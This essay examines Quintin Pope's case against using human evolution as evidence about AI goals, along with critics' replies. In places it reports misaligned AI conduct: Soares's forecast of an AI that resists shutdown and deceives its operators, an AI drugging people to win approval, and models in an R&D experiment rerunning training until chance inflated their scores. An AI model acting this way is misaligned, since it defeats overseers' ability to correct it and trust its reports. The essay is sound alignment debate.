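# Quintin Pope's case that AI models learn values from human data, and that evolution is the wrong comparison

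## The comparison with evolution and why Pope rejects it

Quintin Pope is a machine-learning researcher who argued, in several essays from 2022 and 2023, that human evolution is a poor guide to the goals advanced AI systems will have. The comparison has long been central to writing about the dangers of AI. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, yet it produced people who mostly care about other things. If a process that strict produced creatures with other aims, the argument goes, developers who train an AI on some objective should expect it to end up with a different goal too. Pope replies that selection could shape people only through their genes, while training changes the AI model itself, using text that people have written.

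Inclusive genetic fitness is how well an organism gets copies of its genes into later generations, including copies that its relatives carry. A woman who helps her sister's children survive therefore adds to her own inclusive fitness.

A language model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, ask people which of two answers they prefer, or reward it for completing tasks. Both stages rely on gradient descent, usually in a form called SGD. For each batch of data, a program works out how a slight increase in each weight w would change the model's error L, then moves all the weights at once by a small step in the direction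 that reduces the error. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This repeats until the error is low.

Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system ends up with goals that differ from what its training rewarded. For example, a model rewarded for helpful answers might come to seek approval, and nobody would notice as long as helpful answers also won approval.

### The argument from evolution

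Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in point 16 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that superhuman AI will kill everyone. He argues that training a system hard on an exact measure of error does not make it represent that measure internally and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. His evidence is that humans "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness." He calls this the only known case, and he gives a theoretical reason to expect it to happen again, because a limited search stops at the first solutions that score well, and the inner goals of those solutions do not match the score.

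Two other points on the list also draw on this history. Point 15 concerns timing. People departed from the standard of fitness late and in one burst, when contraception arrived along with a great deal of other technology and much more reflection on their own lives, rather than when they took up farming. Point 21 gives a more abstract reason. Failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but nothing corrects a goal that agrees with the training measure on every case in training and differs from it elsewhere. That reason does not depend on human history, so it would still stand if the comparison with evolution were refuted.

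Yudkowsky still uses the argument. It is central to the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published in September 2025 with MIRI's president Nate Soares. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells the chapter's main example. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, so selection favoured those who enjoyed the taste of sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Likewise, an AI that learned to win human approval might find, once it had more power, that drugging people was the most reliable way to get it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson took the book's lesson to be that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want outside those conditions.

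Soares put the case more carefully a month later on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He described an observer of early humans who has two theories, that humans care about reproduction or that they care about things which happen to go with it. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will leave more children, so humans' reproductive success under ancestral conditions cannot show which is right. Soares argued that good behaviour from today's AI models is equally uninformative about what they care about. He granted that natural selection is not the same as gradient descent, and claimed only that both proceed by small improvements and that natural selection is a known case of such a process going wrong.

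### Pope's essays

Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when he wrote the essays. He helped originate shard theory, a research programme on how human values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. In September 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded him a $50,000 first prize in its essay contest on AI.

Pope makes the case in several texts with different targets. A post from August 2022 on inner alignment is about goals and what evidence should inform expectations about them. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (March 2023) responds to a podcast interview claim by claim, and Pope's fullest account of the mechanism is in a passage he added after readers commented. The prize-winning essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), is mainly about abilities. It disputes Soares's forecast that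 at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly generalize widely and its alignment will not keep up. *AI is easy to control*, which Pope wrote with Nora Belrose in late 2023, makes a broader case for optimism. The April essay is still cited as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes it in a reading list of critiques.

### What selection changes and what gradient descent changes

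In the March 2023 text Pope divides every existing learning process, human or artificial, into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the learner has learned | Connectome (the pattern of connections between brain cells) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies stored learning to the present situation | Activations | Activations |

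The genome specifies the brain's regions, how its cells change with experience, and the inborn reward circuitry that makes some experiences reinforcing. Training code similarly specifies a model's layers, its measure of error and its rule for updating weights. Neither the genome nor the code contains much of what the learner will eventually know. A child's language, skills and opinions accumulate in the connections between brain cells, as a model's do in its weights.

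Evolution works on the top level. It selects among genomes, so it affects a person's values only indirectly, through the learning process that the genome sets up. What that person learns is lost at death unless someone else learns it from them, and children have to learn it afresh from their surroundings, which may include teaching by their elders. This is two-level optimization, an outer search over learning systems that each do their own learning. Gradient descent works on the middle level, adjusting the weights that hold the model's knowledge and any values it has. Its human counterpart is therefore within-lifetime learning, and the nearest counterpart of evolution is the research community that tries out architectures and training methods. A participant in the forum thread *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* matches them in the same way.

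Pope acknowledges that the genome directly wires some circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove. He also says the newborn brain is not a blank slate, because its reward circuitry gives the genome real influence over what a person comes to value, though he claims the genome does not set those values.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this argument. In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that readers will excuse gradient descent because it has "less of an information bottleneck", and accuses them of preferring other data to the one case in which an outer search did produce general intelligence. This is a weak answer to Pope. A single case deserves attention when we don't know why it turned out as it did, but here we have a detailed explanation, and it depends on a feature that AI training lacks.

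*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, offers a better answer. It accepts the difference but draws the opposite conclusion. Everything that selection built into human brains had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That is too little space for a complete guide to lying. Ancestral humans needed to look like good friends, and genes that made them genuine friends were a compact way to achieve that. Gradient descent sets billions or trillions of weights directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it is under much less pressure to make a model friendly in order to make it sound friendly. On this view, the genetic bottleneck partly explains why people are kind at all, and its absence makes AI less likely to develop humanlike values.

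This reply assumes that selection is much more strongly biased toward simple solutions than gradient descent is. Pope had rejected that premise in March 2023, writing that he saw no particular reason to expect such a difference in a direct comparison and that gradient descent already has strong biases toward simplicity. Whoever is right, the supplement partly concedes Pope's main point, because the question is now which solutions gradient descent finds. Researchers can answer that with experiments on neural networks, but not by studying the history of hominids.

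### Two training runs and the case of ice cream

Much of the worry about misalignment concerns generalization, or whether a model trained in situations developers can supervise will still behave well when released into situations they cannot. Human evolution seems to be a precedent, because humans were trained in the ancestral environment and began to behave very differently in the modern one.

Pope objects that no human learned on the savannah and was then transferred to a city. A person alive today has a brain that grew from a genome much like that of her distant ancestors, but it did all its learning in modern surroundings. In machine learning terms, this is like running nearly the same training code twice on different data and getting two different models. Two models trained on different data usually behave more differently from each other than a single model does when its inputs change.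 Anyone who treats the difference between ancient and modern behaviour as a difference between training and deployment will therefore expect too much instability from AI.

In the interview, Yudkowsky gave the example that people evolved to want honey, strawberries and cooked gazelle, but ice cream, once it existed, suited their taste buds better than any of them. In his March text, Pope tells this story in two ways. In the first, evolution trains humans to pursue gazelle meat, then deploys them in the modern world, where they pursue ice cream, so behaviour in training completely fails to predict behaviour afterwards. In the second, the learners are two separate sets of brains. Those in the ancestral environment got reward from gazelle and learned to seek it, while those in the modern environment get reward from ice cream and learn to seek that. The second version is unsurprising and shows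 only that a learner tends to repeat what earned it a reward.

In the second version, ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to reproduce more, so selection favoured reward circuitry that responds to those substances. When a modern child tries ice cream, the circuitry fires and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. Manufacturers profit from strong preferences and design foods to produce them. A commenter under the Alignment Forum copy of *My Objections* said Yudkowsky would tell basically the same story, with one exception. So the two sides broadly agree about the biology but disagree about which stage of it corresponds to training an AI.

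Pope bases his advice to developers on this chain: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He acknowledges that this is not easy, because modern reinforcement learning often uses reward functions that are themselves trained, and their creators do not know exactly what they reward. Critics have focused on this difficulty. The taste for ice cream arose from reward circuitry that worked exactly as selection had built it, and to withhold the reward, somebody would have had to recognise ice cream as a bad case beforehand. Soares's example of flattery shows how hard that can be. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that are both useful and flattering, the data do not determine which quality the model should learn. Pope's account thus replaces the danger that goals drift for no traceable reason with the more familiar danger that people reward the wrong thing, which is easier to study but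 can still do harm.

The argument also depends on training ending before deployment begins. A system that keeps learning while in use would again be like a child trying ice cream for the first time, because it would encounter new rewards that no one controls. Pope acknowledges a similar risk in the April essay, where he says it is riskier for AIs to continuously refine their own training data, because feedback loops could move them away from values that people can live with.

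### Why nobody could have evolved to value fitness

Pope also argues, in the August 2022 post and again in March 2023, that evolution never had a chance of producing people who valued inclusive genetic fitness. Selection can only act on differences between individuals. A person needs some concept of genetic fitness to value it as such, and no one in the ancestral environment had one, because no one knew of genes. Since no one valued it, selection had no differences in this respect to act on. People did differ in how strongly they responded to things they could perceive, such as sweetness, pain and the faces of their children. It would have been an extraordinary coincidence if reward circuitry tuned to those things had also, thousands of years later, made people value a concept from twentieth-century biology. Pope compares it to landing a plane at a particular airport when one can only change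 the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and does not know where the airport is.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had made a related point in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the paper that popularized the term inner alignment. Evolution has to specify the brain through what they call the information funnel of DNA. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected its spread, so a human who aimed at fitness would have needed an inborn model of both, which would have taken a very long genetic description. A drive to eat or avoid pain needs only a short description because it refers to things humans can already sense.

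Language models, by contrast, train on data full of people discussing kindness, honesty and harm. They will therefore presumably have a concept of human values before training ends, and gradient descent can then adjust whatever connects that concept to their behaviour.

A good objection to this strand is that ancestral people did have the concept of a grandchild, and a person who planned her whole life around having as many grandchildren as possible would have come close to maximizing fitness. Yet selection did not produce such people. People care about their children, but also about comfort, curiosity and status, which often take priority. The missing concept therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Pope's premises suggest an answer, though this is a reconstruction: a concept that a brain learns has no fixed location that a gene could refer to, so selection could not easily attach desire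 to "grandchild" even when everyone had the idea. If that is right, the three-level account is the main explanation, and the missing concept is an extreme instance of it.

A model can also have a concept without caring about it. According to the book's supplement, a model doesn't need to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say, or become friendly to imitate friends. Pope would not dispute the general principle. In the March text, he writes that training on an objective almost never produces a system that wants to maximize that objective, and that GPT models predict text without any desire to predict it well. This is nearly the same as the first half of Yudkowsky's point 16. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about what training produces instead, and whether people should expect it to be alien.

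### How much follows if Pope is right

In the April essay, Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human case, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, forecasters have no reason to cite evolution, even as an illustration. That removes one reason to expect misalignment, but it does not show that alignment is easy. Pope acknowledges this in the August 2022 post, where he argues that people are misaligned with their own reward circuitry, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed someone they loved. In that post he put about 4 percent of the weight of evidence on evolution and about 60 percent on how individual people learn, but he later added that his weights had shifted considerably toward results in machine learning. In a footnote to the April essay, he says human learning is more informative than evolution only because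 evolution sets "such a stupidly low bar".

The title's "no evidence" is somewhat too strong against Soares's modest version, because human history does show that a hill-climbing process can produce creatures that do well by its measure for a very long time without aiming at it. But human history doesn't tell us how often gradient descent will do the same. On that question, the forum post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about how trained models generalize should far outweigh an argument from a broad class of comparable cases. Some critics prefer to fix the comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes selective breeding as a closer match than natural selection for training on a particular task. Even the corrected comparison in the forum thread leaves two gaps: one between what an AI values and what scores well in training,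 and one between what it values and what its creators meant it to value. The thread claims only that the second gap is likely to be much smaller than the one between what people value and genetic fitness.

Pope's positive claim, that models take on values from human data, needs its own support. The March text says that most training data come from human text, which makes models more like people than their learning process alone would, and that developers can instil a tendency roughly in proportion to the data that demonstrate it. The April essay says that current models get their values much more from data than from architecture. It also describes how culture let human learning outlive the learner and so outpace genetic change, but it uses this to explain abilities rather than values. The claim that human text does for a model what a culture does for its next generation is a natural reconstruction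 from these passages. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that claim in *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), another part of the book's supplement, arguing that human culture had its effects only through the particular make-up of human brains.

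## Evidence from human prehistory: did culture cause the leap in human abilities?

Pope's account of culture began as a reply to Soares's forecast in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He expects that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. A system that let its operators shut it down throughout training will start to resist shutdown, and may deceive them if that helps. The sharp left turn is the combination of these two events, not just a rapid rise in ability.

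Soares reasons that a mind can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks, but nothing comparable pulls its goals toward the ones its makers prefer. His example is humans, who reached the moon without being bred for rocket engineering, but whose new abilities did not make them pursue genetic fitness. He adds that he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, because humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

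Soares mentioned in the post that some people had replied to him that humans owed their lead simply to the invention of culture, but he chose not to argue the point. Pope's April 2023 essay develops this explanation in detail.

### Learning that died with the learner

In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Humans found a way to pass on part of what they learned, so each generation started with better material to learn from. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* claims that human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time before this, but that the improvement mattered little until learning could accumulate.

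Pope estimates the size of the effect by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 20 years × 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, that leaves about 126,000 updates, compared with one step of natural selection. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

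This calculation counts updates, so it measures speed only if one brain update adds at least as much lasting, useful information as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably does, because the brain probably uses a stronger learning method, but he offers no measurement. The assumption is far from obvious, since a brain update here is half a second of one person's experience, while a generation of selection reflects who survived and had children across a whole population. If a generation of selection were worth a thousand brain updates, culture's advantage would shrink to a factor of about 126. Still, the broader claim doesn't depend on the exact number, because people went from the first writing to spaceflight in about 6,000 years, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

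The comparison with AI depends on how much learning was wasted before culture could pass it on. Brains were doing about a billion steps of learning for each step of selection, and almost all of that learning was lost at death. Pope sees no waste on that scale in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than spreading it over millions of small models with slightly different designs. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run.

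Developers train each new model from scratch, which somewhat resembles the loss of an animal's learning when it dies. But each leading model also uses far more compute than the last. If each used ten times more, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that work would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's compute. Researchers have also tried two-level optimization deliberately. One method spent 10 to 40 times more compute on its inner learning loop than on the outer one. In a later paper, researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

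Pope writes that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company have fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to keep fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but they can learn nothing about that from EVO-Inc.

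Pope does think AI progress could become very fast, by either of two routes. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress would accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out new training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans, because neither route suddenly releases an optimizer orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Researchers can also study early versions of both routes today.

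He also expects most alignment methods to keep working after such advances. Past changes in how developers build and train models have required ordinary engineering adjustments to those methods, even though the people who made the changes were not trying to preserve the methods. His main exception is methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure.

### Whether the human leap is evidence

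Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied after the essay won its prize. He thinks Pope's conditions are much stricter than they need to be. In his view, it doesn't matter whether anyone builds the inner learner deliberately, and the learner only has to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not a billion times more powerful. He also thinks weak supervision could fail as badly as none. Pope answered that his list covers only a leap with the same cause as the human one, and that he never meant it to cover every way alignment could fail. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it also means that we can infer little about the overall risk from the conditions.

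Mowshowitz also argues that both of Pope's routes to fast progress look a lot like culture. AIs that do AI research resemble people working out how to train other people, and AIs that gather data resemble people preparing lessons for their children. An AI that could do a human researcher's job, at machine speed and in many copies, might accelerate the field by orders of magnitude. Pope sees a moderate resemblance for data gathering and little for research. He adds that forecasters should model the causes of each process and ask what follows from the ones they share, rather than judge by resemblance. On speed, Mowshowitz has the better argument. Pope shows that developers are not discarding a vast stock of learning, but automated research could speed up progress without such a stock by finding better methods.

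Mowshowitz then asks us to suppose that civilization had taken millions of years to develop at a steady pace, and that people had consciously pursued genetic fitness. He says it would be crazy if that didn't change our expectations about AI at all, so the history we have must be evidence too.

Pope's answer is about probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization tends to cause sharp left turns, and let L be the human leap. Bayes' rule gives the odds on G after observing L:

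P(G | L) / P(not G | L) = [P(L | G) / P(L | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)]

Pope reads Soares as treating the leap as nearly certain if G is true and very unlikely otherwise. That would make the first fraction on the right enormous and the leap strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the leap was nearly certain even without G, because of the way evolution wasted learning. That would make the fraction close to 1 and the leap almost no evidence about G. He calls Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities.

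Both of them can be right. Suppose someone gives G a 30 percent chance, thinks a steady history had only a 1 percent chance of happening, and would have abandoned G on seeing one. Seeing the leap should raise their estimate for G to 30.3 percent. The leap is then evidence for G, as Mowshowitz says, but the amount is negligible. It is stronger evidence if we are less sure that the leap would have happened even if G were false. With P(L | G) still at 1, someone who puts P(L | not G) at 50 percent should move from 30 percent to 46 percent.

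### What culture changed

Pope's confidence about the leap is justified only if he knows what caused it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that nobody understands the cause well enough to justify that confidence.

Animals already had many ways to pass things on outside the genome. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit emphasizes mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex, which suggests a large capacity for learning by imitation. If passing on more learning offered such huge gains, it is odd that selection had not already favored it.

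Kulveit suggests that the capacity for teaching may have been there all along, and that the change came when ideas began to spread between brains faster than they died out. This started a second evolutionary search, which worked on ideas instead of genes and found things like fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a fantasy world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets a human ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. A species could be well able to teach the string and gain nothing from that ability until somebody stumbled on it. Progress would then come in a jump, and measuring the species' teaching capacity would not have predicted when.

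Modern humans are a poor guide to how the leap in human abilities happened, because roughly ten thousand generations of life with culture have reshaped our genes. Our unusual ability to absorb knowledge may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Kulveit points out that chihuahuas are very unlike wolves because of selective breeding, not because their ancestors had latent loyalty and harmlessness.

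Pope replied that the animals' channels were already full. He said those channels gave each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes provided, whereas human culture let the advantage keep growing. Kulveit answered that imitation could carry more than animals had to teach, so something other than capacity must have limited what they passed on. Jacob Cannell, another participant, argued that none of these channels could carry much general knowledge of the world without symbolic language. Kulveit took that as support for his own view. He said language is more like new software than extra data, and that people have taught sign language to apes without changing the apes' brains.

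Other commenters disagreed about the timing. One contrasted human technology with Neanderthal stone tools, which the commenter said did not advance in half a million years. That is an overstatement, but the contrast suggests that a species can have culture without runaway progress. Another commenter noted that *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and did not at first pull far ahead of its relatives. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago and arose independently in six places. This commenter suspects that brains were slowly reorganizing in the meantime, which would make culture only part of the explanation.

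Pope later described the reserve of lost learning as necessary for the leap but perhaps not sufficient. This claim is easier to defend but less informative about AI. If the leap also required an invention like language, AI developers might stumble on a similar one, and we couldn't predict that from how they spend their compute. Kulveit doesn't show that any such invention remains to be found, but he gives good reason to doubt that P(L | not G) is close to 1, so the human leap regains some of its value as evidence.

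### Whether people failed at fitness

Soares's argument also depends on the human case being a failure of alignment, which some writers deny. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by the number of gene copies and finds that humans have done more than ten thousand times better than a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of some that died out. A critic in the comments objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the species suffers. By that standard, people who could have more children and knowingly choose not to are failing.

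Kaj Sotala argues that selection never targeted fitness, only particular traits, such as pale colouring in moths and then, once soot had blackened the cities, dark colouring. Fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. Humans still have the desires that selection favoured, including those to have sex, have children and protect them. Foragers already limited their families, sometimes by infanticide, while farmers, who had more use for children, had more of them, so contraception was not a sudden break with the past. This argument makes it harder to say that modern people have abandoned what selection shaped them to want. But few people aim at genetic fitness itself, which was Soares's central point, and Pope accepts it.

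### Learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects a sharp left turn. In a 2023 comment on the essay, he observed that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also kept improving without outside data and became superhuman within days. Language models could not keep improving their own weights in a comparable way, but Byrnes expected that someone would eventually give them this ability, and that progress might then be very fast.

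In a 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes divided scientific progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. He argued that Pope's account of culture explains how ideas are produced and passed on but leaves out the selecting and building. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AI that can do all of this by itself in any field. He thought the turn would probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. Each discovery would give the AI new options and new ways of seeing its situation, so its earlier good behaviour might not last.

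Pope had answered the 2023 comment by arguing that self-improvement goes far only where good outputs are easy to tell from bad ones. Developers can sample many outputs from a model, keep those that a checker scores highly, and train the next model on them. Repeating this helps only as long as the scores reflect real quality, and in most fields they eventually stop doing so. Chess and mathematics are exceptions because the rules of chess determine who won and a computer can verify a proof. Nobody has an equally reliable and convenient checker for scientific theories or military strategies.

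Byrnes replied in his review that people built modern mathematics without proof-checking software. They relied on a sense of which ideas were plausible, and that sense improved with practice. An AI with similar judgement could make a lot of progress in fields where Pope expects it to stall.

### Evidence from mathematics and AI research

Mathematics has the kind of reliable checker that Pope's argument requires. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer checks every step, so an AI can propose proofs, keep the ones that pass and learn from them. Byrnes gives AlphaProof as an example in his review.

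AI success in mathematics does little to decide between Pope and Byrnes, because Pope had named mathematics as a field where self-improvement could go very far, and Byrnes had written that AIs could keep getting better at proofs with Lean to check them. Lean can reject a faulty step, but somebody still has to judge which approach is worth trying. Byrnes calls that kind of judgement the engine and steering wheel of progress.

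AI research is a more revealing test because its experiments do produce scores, but the scores are noisy and take a lot of time and money to get. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. Their results were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but only 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have got this result by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

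Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and the transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate their results. This looks much like the breakdown Pope described, in which a score stops tracking quality, but it was only one task and did not test a loop in which each model trains its successor. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it fully, though Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

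OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures progress on the company's own research. In October, its agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programmers can run such code and time it, so Pope's rule does not obviously predict that gap, and a good way to check the work is evidently not enough to make an agent good at it.

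These figures show AI moving quickly along Pope's first route to fast progress, but they don't show that it has reached the point where he expects a sharp acceleration. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

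Success rates that double or nearly triple in seven months are rising fast, but people still have some time to watch and respond. This fits Pope's expectations better than an overnight jump would, but it doesn't refute Soares, because his threshold may still lie ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so a sudden change might be difficult to see coming. None of these results test whether alignment would fail along with such a change. To test this, researchers would have to compare a system's goals before and after a long period of learning by itself in fields where nothing checks its answers.

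## Evidence from how people acquire values: is pretraining like an upbringing?

In the August 2022 post, Pope proposes that the way individual people acquire values during their lives is a better guide than evolution to what a trained model will value. Learning in a brain and gradient descent both change the learner itself. Both adjust a huge number of connections, whereas the genome is tiny by comparison, and experience with neural networks suggests that size greatly affects how a system learns. The human species evolved only once, but billions of people have each acquired values, with somewhat different genes and in different surroundings. Researchers can watch people learn today and run experiments on them, while the selection pressures on early humans remain largely guesswork.

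Nearly all of the billions of people who have acquired values had similar reward circuitry and were raised by other humans, so they are weaker evidence than a sample that large would usually be. We can learn from them how values vary with upbringing, but hardly anything about what values a very different learner would acquire from the same upbringing. Pope grants that people are a tiny sample of possible minds and replies that human evolution is an even narrower one. That is a good reason to prefer human learning to evolution as a comparison, but it doesn't make human learning a good guide to AI.

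In 2022, Pope gave human learning a weight of 60 percent and evolution 4 percent, leaving 36 percent for everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and machine learning. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered", and he gave no new figures when he later shifted toward machine-learning results.

### What people do with reward

Pope observes that people tend to value what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving this person enormous power would change that.

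People do not simply want reward, as Pope's example of the deadly pleasure button shows. Pressing the button would be wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward circuitry. People who refuse to press it pass up the greatest reward on offer because they still hold values they formed before the button existed, and Pope counts this as inner misalignment. The example is reassuring for anyone who fears that an AI will seize control of its own reward signal, but less reassuring for a developer who is counting on the AI to want exactly what training rewarded.

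Some people do pursue something like direct stimulation of their own reward circuitry. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the alignment researcher Sam Marks compared addiction to forming a drive for such stimulation. Suppose a model learns in pretraining that users have a thumbs-up button, and that in post-training they press it exactly when they are happy. Marks sees no obvious reason why the model should come to value the happiness rather than the button press.

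### What Pope and Belrose say about children

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope told the host, Daniel Filan, that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process as people, as far as possible. His reason is that nobody can list everything people value. He compared this approach to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. A photograph captures the image more precisely, but a person who paints a copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint without having thought of either. Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever can be measured. Pope replied that the analogy fails on this point because there is no working alternative to deep learning that would correspond to the camera.

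Pope thinks deep learning already has much in common with how people learn. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and a smaller amount of reinforcement steers what it has learned. A language model likewise learns to predict text, and a little reinforcement learning then steers it. But a brain gets reward from birth, while developers usually add reward only after pretraining. Pope welcomed a method that labels pretraining text by how good the behaviour in it is, because reward that arrived only after childhood "would be absurd for a biological organism". His description of how models are usually trained fit 2023 better than it fits today, since developers now do far more reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming.

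*AI is easy to control* makes a different argument, based on how children are raised. Pope and Belrose point out that parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments. These tools are crude and children often rebel, yet "most people do assimilate the values of their culture pretty well". They argue that developers should do better than parents, because developers can adjust a model's weights directly and repeat an experiment from the same starting point. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), Pope says that AI is "a lot easier to control than people are", and that he worries more about what people will do with it, such as imposing more effective censorship.

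Pope and Belrose also argue in the essay that shared values cannot be very complicated. A society can divide science among specialists, but its values "must remain simple enough to be learned by children within a few years". They conclude that an AI will learn these values early, before it becomes dangerous.

The claim that pretraining is an upbringing summarizes their view, though they don't quite make it in these sources. It combines the interview's comparison of pretraining with the brain's predictions, the essay's point that children absorb their culture, and Pope's observation in March 2023 that most training text comes from people. That text is full of people making choices and praising or blaming one another for them, so a model is exposed to human values through concrete examples, much as a child is.

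### What children bring with them

Byrnes thinks the essay's passage on children conflates two explanations. In one, people have inborn drives to fit in, imitate role models and care about others. In the other, parents and society mould children with rewards and punishments. Byrnes favours the first, and says that crediting adults with making children kind is almost as absurd as crediting them with giving children four-chambered hearts. He accepts that adults can do great harm, for example by isolating a child or exposing it to lead. Seth Herd, another commenter, adds that some people become sociopaths after a normal upbringing, which suggests that genes matter.

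Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from If Anyone Builds It, using the example of the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man. It failed, they say, because human nature reasserted itself. They conclude that lessons that work on children depend on human brains and will not instil human morality in an AI. The Soviet case shows only that upbringing cannot make people into just anything. A model has no human nature to get in the way of its training, though it may also lack the part of human nature that makes children receptive to kindness.

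Pope does not think children are blank slates. When Filan raised the finding that twins raised apart have many similar preferences, Pope said his starting assumption for any trait is half genes and half environment. He thinks a person's specific religion depends mostly on culture, but genes could still affect how religious someone is, for instance if inborn reward circuitry made feelings of awe more rewarding for some people than for others.

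This fifty-fifty guess is easy to misread because twin studies only explain why people differ. If all children were born with an equally strong desire for company, that desire would not show up in the results, however much it helped them learn to be kind. Such shared drives are the ones a language model might lack.

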